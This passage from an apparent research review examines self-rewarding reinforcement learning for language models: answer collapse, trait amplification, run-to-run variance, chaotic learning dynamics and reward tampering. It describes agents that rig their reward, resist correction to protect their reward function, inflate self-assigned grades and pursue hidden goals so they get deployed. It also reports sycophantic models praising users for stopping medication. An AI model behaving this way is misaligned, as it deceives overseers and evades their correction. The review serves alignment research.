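- **Repetition.** This happened with both entropy-based rewards, which average over words. Suppose a hundred-word answer has an average log-probability of −0.3 per word. Adding 900 words of a repeated phrase, at −0.01 per word, improves the average to about −0.04 without improving the answer.
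- **Gradual decline.** Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority vote looks only at the final answer, so padding or trimming the text earns nothing by itself.

Other groups' results only partly fit this scheme. Self-certainty seems to have done fairly little harm in He and colleagues' runs, but it drove accuracy to zero in two of Lu and colleagues' models and led to collapse in every setting Rahman and colleagues tried. Zhang and colleagues sometimes saw answers suddenly become much shorter, even though all three of their rewards were averages, which should favour padding. Knowing the reward narrows down the likely failures but isn't enough to predict which one will occur.

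Lu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why self-certainty fails. As training continued, certainty became more uneven within each response, so a rising average did not mean that the model had become surer of every part. They also trained variants that rewarded only some of the words. Rewarding the most certain tenth brought fast gains and a large later loss, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement. An average over the whole response combines these signals, and the model can raise it by becoming more certain of words that were never in doubt.

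### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. The reward was the average log-probability of the words in a rollout. Each run lasted 100 updates, with eight rollouts per update. After each update, they checked the answer the model gave when it always chose its most probable next word.

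In 22 of the 25 runs, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. With so few problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 per cent.

The three exceptions can be explained by which rollouts earned the most reward. On the two problems that the model learned to solve, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, even though the model's default answer was wrong. On the problem it stopped being able to solve, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. A forecaster who knew only the default answer would have been right about 22 of the 25 problems, and checking which rollouts earned the most reward would have given some warning about the other three.

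These runs agree fairly well with the theory that training strengthens an existing preference. But each run used only one problem, so no other problem could interfere.

### One answer to every question

Some models trained on large sets of problems ended in a state that the single-question theory doesn't predict. After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered every prompt with a 1 surrounded by meaningless text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it replied with only the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

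In Rahman and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B run, the model reasoned correctly on some problems but still answered 0. At step 846, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose had to be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both replies earned the full reward because all the other rollouts had also answered 0. Someone who read only the working would have concluded that the model could solve these problems, but an automatic check of the final answers would have marked both wrong.

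The model can stay in this state because a constant answer always wins the vote. But it would get the same reward by settling on a different answer for each question, which is what Theorem 1 predicts. The theorem also predicts that the model will still write ordinary solutions leading to those answers. A reply consisting of "espionage" and a boxed 1 contradicts both predictions.

The problem here is the theorem's assumption that a question's majority answer never changes, not its proof. With shared weights, updates on other questions can change that answer.

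A small example shows how one answer can take over. Suppose a single adjustable number, $b$, raises or lowers the score of the answer "1" on every question. Let $p$ be the probability of "1" on some question. If "1" wins the vote, a simple policy-gradient update raises $b$ by an average amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. If another answer with probability $m$ wins, the update lowers $b$ by an average amount proportional to $pm$.

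In a set of 100 questions, suppose "1" is the favourite on five, with a probability of 0.3. These five push $b$ up by $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 1.05$. On the other 95, "1" has a probability of 0.05. If those questions are easy and their favourites have a probability of 0.6, they push $b$ down by $95 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 = 2.85$, so "1" becomes rarer. If they are hard, and the answers are so scattered that the favourites have a probability of only 0.1, the downward push is 0.475, so $b$ rises and "1" becomes more likely on every question. Once its odds have slightly more than doubled, "1" overtakes the old favourites on all 95 questions and wins those votes too, so every question then pushes $b$ up.

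The example leaves out the weights that respond to particular questions, which push the model's answer to each question towards the one it already gives most often. In a large training set, each question comes up only once per pass, whereas a weight like $b$ can change at every step. The example also fits Shafayat and colleagues' observation that collapse came sooner on harder problems. But it is only an illustration, and none of these experiments traced the takeover through the weights of a real model.

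Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a steady supply of new problems leads the model to give a single answer to all of them. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's rollouts came to agree on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high, so the answers still differed from problem to problem. This is close to the endpoint in the theorem, because the updates stop once all the rollouts for each problem agree. But new problems can't be essential, since Rahman and colleagues' model had gone through the same 1,024 science problems about 50 times by the step at which it answered 0.

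Shared weights can also make the outcome better than the theorem predicts, because training on a wrong answer to one problem can correct the answer to another. He and colleagues trained their model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two problems outside the training changed from wrong to right. The same two had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

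In another experiment, He and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 AIME problems. Before training, a vote among 1,024 rollouts gave the right answer on about 51 per cent of the problems. If training had only made the model more likely to give its original majority answers, single attempts would have ended at about that level. They reached 68 per cent, equivalent to about five more problems. Shafayat and colleagues, who compared votes before and after similar training, found only limited gains. The initial majority answers therefore don't set a firm limit on accuracy, and they don't protect against collapse either.

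### Models that grade their own work

The published runs in which models grade their own writing are much shorter. In the original Self-Rewarding experiment of 2024, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went through two rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. Its replies also more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer replies, so the rise in win rate probably overstates the gain in quality.

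"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" argues that such training soon stops helping because the model's answers improve while its judging doesn't. Its method therefore trains the judging as well. On a length-corrected version of the same test, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from about 23 to 39 per cent. Both experiments used an outside judge for the final scores, which makes the gains more credible. But a few rounds can't show whether self-graded writing eventually declines as self-voted mathematics does.

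In the nearest thing to a longer test, He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining given numbers into an expression with a target value. The model judged each of its own expressions true or false, and this verdict was the reward. The reward became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began producing wrong answers that passed the check, and then recovered. True performance kept rising, and both models ended well ahead of versions trained on a confidence reward.

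The recovery is encouraging, but He and colleagues report only that the reward's accuracy settled above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing on a true-or-false question. The result also depended on the wording of the check. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two prompts, while its instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60 per cent to over 80. The result may not carry over to writing, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one that works, but judging an essay is not clearly easier than writing one.

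### Models that set their own problems

R-Zero pairs a model that sets problems with a solver. Over three rounds, the solver based on Qwen3-4B gained about 6.5 percentage points on mathematics tests. The solver was trained on majority answers as labels, and the share of these that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over the same rounds.

The design encourages this because it rewards the problem-setter for keeping the solver unsure, and votes are least reliable on problems the solver is unsure about. The reward also gives some protection against the solver giving the same answer every time, because a solver that always answered 0 would never be unsure, and the problem-setter would get little reward. But the problem-setter can also keep the solver unsure by writing ambiguous or unsolvable problems, which teach the solver nothing useful.

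Related systems mostly change how they choose problems. According to He and colleagues, SeRL filters the proposed problems and does not directly reward the problem-setter, SQLM rewards problems of medium difficulty, and CPMobius rewards the problem-setter for changes in the solver's performance. The solver in these systems still learns from self-generated rewards, so better problems alone do not remove the risk of learning from wrong votes.

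Yang and colleagues extend their warning about self-judging to such systems, where the problem-setter can also adapt to the solver and the rewards while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls. R-Zero's average test scores were still rising slightly after three rounds, but the falling accuracy of its labels suggests that further rounds could not simply repeat the early gains.

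## How much does the outcome depend on chance and small choices?

If self-training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, a slight tendency to flatter users could become extreme after enough rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Growth was rare in most of their experiments, and it usually didn't recur when they repeated the runs where it had happened.

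### Traits in models trained on their own outputs

In each experiment, Roe and colleagues trained a model on a small set of examples of one trait. This seeded model produced new text, the next model trained on that text, and so on for several cycles. The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and gushing tone ("bliss"), pessimism about Nvidia shares, and misalignment, which here meant a tendency to give reckless advice. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's replies to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

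The group used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's replies to people asking for advice. In synthetic document training, it imitated free-form documents instead. Both methods normally restarted from the original model each cycle, so only the text carried over. Neither uses a reward, so they are relevant to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The third method, DPO, is closer to reinforcement learning. The training program marked the newest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, without checking the quality of either, and each cycle continued from the newest weights.

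Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4 per cent. The clearest cases occurred with 30 documents per cycle, but with 50 the same traits held steady or faded. In supervised fine-tuning, the lucky trait grew when seeded with 24 examples but had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when seeded with 26. More data tended to preserve a trait without strengthening it.

Amplification by imitation often made the model incoherent. One model happened to reach nearly the maximum score by replying mostly with strings of emojis. Roe and colleagues think this loss of coherence naturally limits amplification, but, worryingly, some models in their own sycophancy runs stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

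Continual preference training amplified traits much more reliably. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 answer pairs per cycle, however strong the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits stayed level except in one case, where growth stopped after the second cycle.

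Carrying the weights forward can't fully explain the difference, although Roe and colleagues attribute it to continual training. They also tried document training without restarts and saw no amplification. Preference training pushes the model in a consistent direction, since each update moves it towards its latest answers and away from the original ones. As long as the latest answers show more of the trait than the original ones did, the effects of successive updates accumulate.

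### Repeating the runs that amplified

Roe and colleagues repeated some of the fine-tuning runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seeded model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of those 43, while the other traits grew in 7 of 110 reruns. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew again in 1 of 170.

That last figure is weaker evidence about established traits than it seems, because the seeding itself was sensitive to small changes. Increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 raised hopelessness from above 5 points to above 40. A retrained model therefore often lacked the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

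The reruns also cast doubt on the apparent sharp threshold between 24 and 26 examples. None of the 20 reruns of lucky runs that had amplified did so again, even though they used the same seeded model and settings. A new random seed was enough to stop the growth, so the two extra examples may explain little of the difference.

These results partly support the view that runaway drift is rarer than people feared, since a model that imitates its predecessor usually keeps a trait or loses some of it. They also suggest that drift is hard to foresee where it does occur, because the same settings and starting model can lead to either outcome. Even a 4 per cent chance of growth matters to a developer with many traits to worry about, because if 50 traits each had that chance, about two would be expected to grow.

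The optimistic reading also applies least to the systems that matter most here, those trained on majority votes or confidence. This training keeps updating one set of weights and favours some outputs over others, so it resembles continual preference training more than imitation. Under continual preference training, traits often grew, and the direction of growth was fairly easy to guess, though its size varied from trait to trait. These findings come from small experiments, mostly with a few dozen to a few hundred examples per cycle, and may not hold for the much larger training runs of commercial developers.

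### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two runs can also differ in ways that the developer's usual test doesn't reveal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on new data of the kind used in training. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of those models a run produces.

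Underspecification, in which different training runs learn different behaviour, differs from the familiar problem of misleading data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Since the marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, every run should learn to rely on them in roughly the same way. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training systems with different seeds and then giving them stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. They found it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

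Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap wherever two strategies earn the same reward. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, illustrated this with a toy model that has one unsuccessful way of thinking and two successful ones. The successful ones earn the same reward $r$ in training, but one of them fails on new tasks. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, then under exact updates

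$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(r-\bar r)(p_1-p_2)$$

The more common of two strategies becomes even more common, even though the reward doesn't favour it. Geodesic started the model from different mixtures of the two. The training curves were identical, but the trained policies behaved differently on new tasks.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a comparable result in a language model built to contain two policies, labelled Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions raised accuracy on that set, while accuracy on the other set fell to zero, even though the underlying questions were identical. Training had selected one policy and suppressed the other. Because the researchers planted both policies, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

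### How much runs vary

Researchers noticed the effect of random seeds in reinforcement learning well before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally suggest that the groups had used different algorithms. Both groups had used the same one, so comparisons based on a few runs can mislead.

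Recent measurements on language models show much less variation in average scores. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model ended with success rates of 46.8, 48.0 and 48.8 per cent. *DAGent* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do research, reports standard deviations below 1.6 percentage points. For programming, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found variation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 points at 32 billion.

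Scores on narrower tests can vary more between runs. In *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that work with images, one training recipe's scores had a standard deviation of 1.08 points over all tests but 3.36 on questions about scientific charts. All these figures come from three runs per recipe, which is too few to measure the spread well. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.08 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 6.8.

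Some traits vary far more between training runs than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three models trained to reason in Greek with the same supervised recipe but different random seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, and the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent, but all three models always reasoned in Greek. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), another supervised study, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ended at 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case, so only the direction of the change was predictable.

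None of the reinforcement learning runs in these comparisons used a self-generated reward. With majority voting, chance also affects the reward, so the spread could well be larger.

### Why the run is the unit to count

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, with an answer key as the reward. To test whether its decisions depended on the content of its reasoning, they scored the difference between the effect of cutting the reasoning short and the effect of replacing it with filler. Three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant when they treated the test items as independent evidence, so a researcher with only the second run would have confidently reported the opposite conclusion from the other two runs.

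The mistake is to treat more test questions as more evidence about the training method. If a researcher trains $n$ models and gives each one $m$ questions, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ the spread between questions. Extra questions reduce only the second term. Suppose that runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points and that a typical model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly. With one run and 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points. With 100,000 questions it is still 2.0.

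Mendi and Bent also tried a reward meant to make decisions depend more on the reasoning. The three runs with this reward scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, which is 0.056 higher on average than with the ordinary reward. With each run counted as one observation, the standard error of that difference is about 0.054, so the experiment provides little evidence that the new reward worked.

A few runs can be enough to distinguish a large effect from chance. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained 70-billion-parameter models on programming tasks with faulty tests, which taught them to cheat. They then scored each model on ten measures of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. Five runs from an ordinary model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs from a model that had first been trained on documents presenting such cheating as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Only one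 of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four puts the four highest scores in the second group, so p = 0.008.

For a frozen model, individual questions are the right unit of analysis, because users will get that model and not another run of the recipe. Forecasting what a recipe will produce requires several runs, and perhaps many if the danger is an occasional bad run. If one run in ten develops a dangerous trait, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of three trial runs will develop it.

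### When learning is chaotic

People often call any sensitive process chaotic, but the strict meaning is narrower. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially on average, while the system keeps moving within limits and never settles. If the gap starts at $\delta_0$, then while it remains small it is roughly

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

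where $\lambda$, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found such behaviour in two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the first player chooses move $i$, $y$ the second player's probabilities, and $A$ the first player's payoffs. In the limit of very small learning steps, reinforcement learning follows

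$$\dot{x}_i=x_i\big[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay\big]$$

A move becomes more likely when it does better than the player's average. The second player follows the same rule with its own payoffs. These equations contain no randomness, so any unpredictability comes from the learning itself.

When ties in rock-paper-scissors scored zero for both players, their probabilities of choosing each move changed in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then made each tie add 0.25 to one player's score and subtract 0.25 from the other's. If the first player began with 50 per cent rock, 3 per cent paper and 47 per cent scissors, the path was chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.017. With 4 per cent paper and 46 per cent scissors, it was regular. Starting with 1 per cent paper gave an exponent of 0.049, which means a tiny error grows a millionfold in about 280 units of time. Measuring the starting probabilities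 a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 140 units. However, each player's long-run average payoff is the same on every path, so it can be predicted even when the sequence of strategies can't.

Sato and colleagues found chaos by numerical calculation. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues proved that it occurs in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), for a large crowd repeatedly choosing between two routes that slow down as more people use them. In the simplest version, everyone learns at the same rate $a$. If $x$ is the share on the first route and $b$ is the share at which the routes are equally fast, the log-odds of choosing the first route change by $-a(x-b)$ each round. Suppose $b=0.6$ and 70 per cent start on the first route. At a learning rate of 2, that share falls to 66 and then 63 per cent. At a rate of 20, it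 goes to 24, then 99.8, then 13 per cent, because the crowd overreacts each round.

Bielawski and colleagues allow people to learn at different rates. If the routes have different travel times, fast enough learning always produces chaos, even though everyone would benefit if their choices settled. The average share of people on each route still converges to its equilibrium value, but trips take longer on average than they would if choices settled.

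### Could the same happen in self-play or self-reward?

Chaos needs something that keeps reversing earlier gains. In rock-paper-scissors, playing rock more often eventually makes rock a worse choice, because the opponent learns to play paper. Majority-vote training on a single question instead reinforces earlier gains. Under exact updates, two policies with the same favourite answer keep the same gap in log-odds while both approach certainty, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, whereas in a chaotic system small differences grow.

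Self-play is a better candidate for chaotic learning. In R-Zero, the problem-setter and the solver have opposing incentives, so progress by either one changes the other's rewards. Curiosity rewards might also qualify, because an action stops being surprising once the learner can predict its result. Having more learners may make chaos more likely. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that, in games with random payoffs and many possible moves, the range of settings in which learning stabilises shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

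Still, opposing incentives aren't enough to make tiny differences multiply, since many of the rock-paper-scissors paths were regular. The learning would also have to continue for long enough, with steps that don't become too small. R-Zero's three rounds are too few to tell whether this happens. A game with a handful of adjustable probabilities is also very different from a neural network with billions of weights.

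A direct test for chaos would be to train two copies from almost identical weights, with the same data and random numbers, and measure whether the gap between them keeps growing exponentially. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on neural networks outside reinforcement learning. Tiny disturbances early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, but the effect weakened quickly as training went on. Which solution a run reaches therefore seems to be determined early, rather than by chaos that lasts throughout training.

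### Chaos, near-ties and sampling noise

Chaos, a near-tie between two stable endpoints, and plain sampling noise can all make two runs differ, but they call for different forecasts:

| Source of sensitivity | What happens | What would improve a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small differences keep multiplying and the system never settles | More precise measurement helps for a limited time; long-run averages may still be predictable |
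| Near-tie | The system settles, but a small change at the start can switch the endpoint | Precise measurement of the starting policy |
| Sampling noise | Randomly chosen rollouts push runs in different directions | More rollouts or smaller steps; several runs to estimate the spread |

Sampling noise has little lasting effect if every run is heading for the same endpoint. But near a tie it can decide the result permanently, as in the close votes calculated earlier. In Geodesic's toy model, neither successful strategy gains on the other when updates are exact and the starting probabilities are equal. With a finite number of rollouts, repeated runs reach different endpoints.

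The reruns by Roe and colleagues seem to fit this mixture. The same seeded model sometimes amplified hopelessness and sometimes didn't, so its starting state alone did not determine the outcome. But hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 reruns and the lucky trait in none of 20, so the starting model, the trait or the settings clearly changed the odds. These experiments don't test for chaos, because each rerun drew new random numbers. A forecaster can reasonably give a probability that a trait will grow in a loop like this, but estimating it would require repeated runs from the same starting model.

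## What changes when the learner can influence its own reward?

Majority-vote training shifts the reward as a side effect of each update. An agent that plans ahead could also shift its reward on purpose, by choosing actions that make later rewards easier to earn. Theorists worked out when an agent would gain by doing this, mostly before anyone trained language models on their own votes. They studied idealised agents that know how their actions lead to rewards and choose the best plan. Their results therefore show what incentives a reward creates, but a real learner may not follow them.

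### Steering what the agent learns to value

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that has to learn its reward function while already trying to maximise it. The main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as settling which career counts as success. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

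Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then does best by asking the mother. Her answer determines the reward function, though it tells the child nothing new. Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored better under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine.

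Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To define this, let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, $\pi$ the agent's policy, and $P(R\mid h)$ the probability that the history leads the agent to adopt reward function $R$. The reward function that the agent will adopt on average is

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy from every point in the episode, and riggable otherwise. Majority voting is about as riggable as a process can be, because a policy that always answers 398 makes 398 the rewarded answer.

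A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If a child's parents always agree, for example, asking either one just reveals what they both think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that makes it earn the reward if the other colour wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

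Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function it might adopt, as the child did by accepting a penalty to ask the mother. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice if its reward functions are suitably relabelled. The paper also proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour. This does not guarantee that the behaviour is what anyone intended. For example, if each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the counterpart rewards a child whose parents would both say "banker" with 1.5 times the banking reward minus half the medical one.

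Designers can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened under some fixed policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

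In a small simulated version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An ordinary agent learned not to ask. It left the career undecided and went for the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9. Judged by the "doctor" answer it had avoided, it scored −0.1. An agent that used the answer the mother would have given went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

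The disadvantage is that designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem because people often stay involved so that they can correct mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar dilemma for systems that can change their users' preferences. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each one may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

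### Present and future reward functions

An agent with a fixed, known reward function may still be able to tamper with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes the reward or feed that function false information. A self-driving car would be feeding it false information if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

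Their main example of the first is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on other squares that switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

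A standard agent judges a future state by the reward function that will then be in force. Everitt and colleagues compare it with an agent that judges every future state by its present function. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the reward function at that time and $k$ the present, the two agents maximise

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The second agent comes in two versions. One foresees that a changed reward function will change its own later behaviour. The other plans as if it will follow its present function for ever, even though it won't if the function changes. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and count only the reward per step once everything is in place:

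| Plan | Future function | Present function, foreseeing changed behaviour | Present function, ignoring later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Let the user correct the function, which leads to collecting the diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Switch the diamond's value to +1, which leads to collecting everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The standard agent rewrites its reward function and collects everything. The agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour protects its current one, so it avoids the user, who would correct it, and collects rocks, which are the wrong objects. The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. Its direct route passes the user, so the user corrects it and it then collects the diamond, as the designers intended.

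Judging future outcomes by the present reward function removes the learner's incentive to inflate its reward, but can give it an incentive to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues note that this resistance may be useful if accidental changes to the function are the main danger, and harmful if the original function is wrong.

Their results assume, among other things, that the reward function does not affect the world directly. If other agents could see an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to win their cooperation. The analysis also treats the reward function as a separate part of the system. When one network acts as both policy and judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, an update to either role can alter the other, so the results don't carry over directly.

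Neither version prevents an agent from falsifying the input to its reward function. In another grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and its present reward function would score those pictures highly. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that taped up the pictures may still believe they are fake. This only works if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

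### Which design does today's training resemble?

Two standard algorithms roughly match the two versions. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best-looking actions will follow, so it may naturally ignore later changes to the reward. SARSA learns from the actions that actually follow, so some variants may take those changes into account.

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO instead. GRPO scores each rollout with the signal in use at that step. A rollout gets no credit for making later rewards easier to earn, so the policy has no incentive to corrupt future votes. In this respect, GRPO is closest to the agent that ignores later changes. The vote can still deteriorate, so an analysis of incentives alone would not predict the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and others observed.

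The comparison also fails because a trained policy doesn't necessarily plan. The models that ended up giving one answer to every question could have done so without any internal representation of the vote.

A model can likewise learn to inflate its own grades without planning to. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer a question and then grade the answer from 0 to 1, using the grade as the reward. The grade was part of the output, so ordinary updates made high grades more likely. On a summarising task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. A version trained on outside scores reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

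Some of this overrating had nothing to do with the reward. On the summarising task, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 even when training did not use them.

Africa and Ting also prove that if a top grade is always available, and honest work earns at most $r<1$ on average, choosing the top grade is better by at least $1-r$. This predicts the grades but not the answers, because a model earns the same reward for giving the top grade to a good answer or a bad one. In the experiments, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, whereas Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of single-digit arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as separate sources of reward. But good work earned nothing in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that training left much of Mistral's existing arithmetic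 skill intact.

### Does reward become the goal?

The theory of tampering assumes an agent that aims for reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training usually won't produce such an agent. In policy-gradient training, reward serves only to adjust the weights. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later work out that pressing its own reward button would change its weights. If training has made it care about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because the change would make it a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying.

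One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs require the learner to explore far more than any real system does, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, the same updates favour reaching the goal, reaching red things and obtaining reward. This is a reply to another objection, that training selects for high reward and therefore for agents that seek it. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose main aim is to maximise it.

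The essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't use an explicit model of the world, and Turner concedes that other algorithms might produce agents that aim for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites a stronger objection from the online writer Gwern, who held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a system that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward. Maximising reward is part of its design, so that goal doesn't have to emerge from training.

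Turner also left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This matters because the pretraining data already includes text about rewards, graders and training. The model may therefore be able to reason about how to please a grader from the start, and updates can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to high scores.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) examines which motives would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Its example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and satisfying a reward model. The agent might score well because it wants reward. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and score well so that its developers deploy it. Or it might have a set of narrow habits that together earn full reward. All three can earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on the tendencies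 the agent started with, as in Geodesic's toy model. It also depends on which motives are easiest for the network to represent and which behaviours the agent happened to try.

The same essay gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training becomes more varied. An agent that works out what will score well can succeed in unfamiliar tasks where narrow habits fail, and updates then strengthen that approach. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy model of this intuition, in which the advantage of reward-seeking depends on whether lessons from one environment transfer to others. Reward-seeking may also improve faster than some other motives, because thinking explicitly about reward could help an agent discover what earns it.

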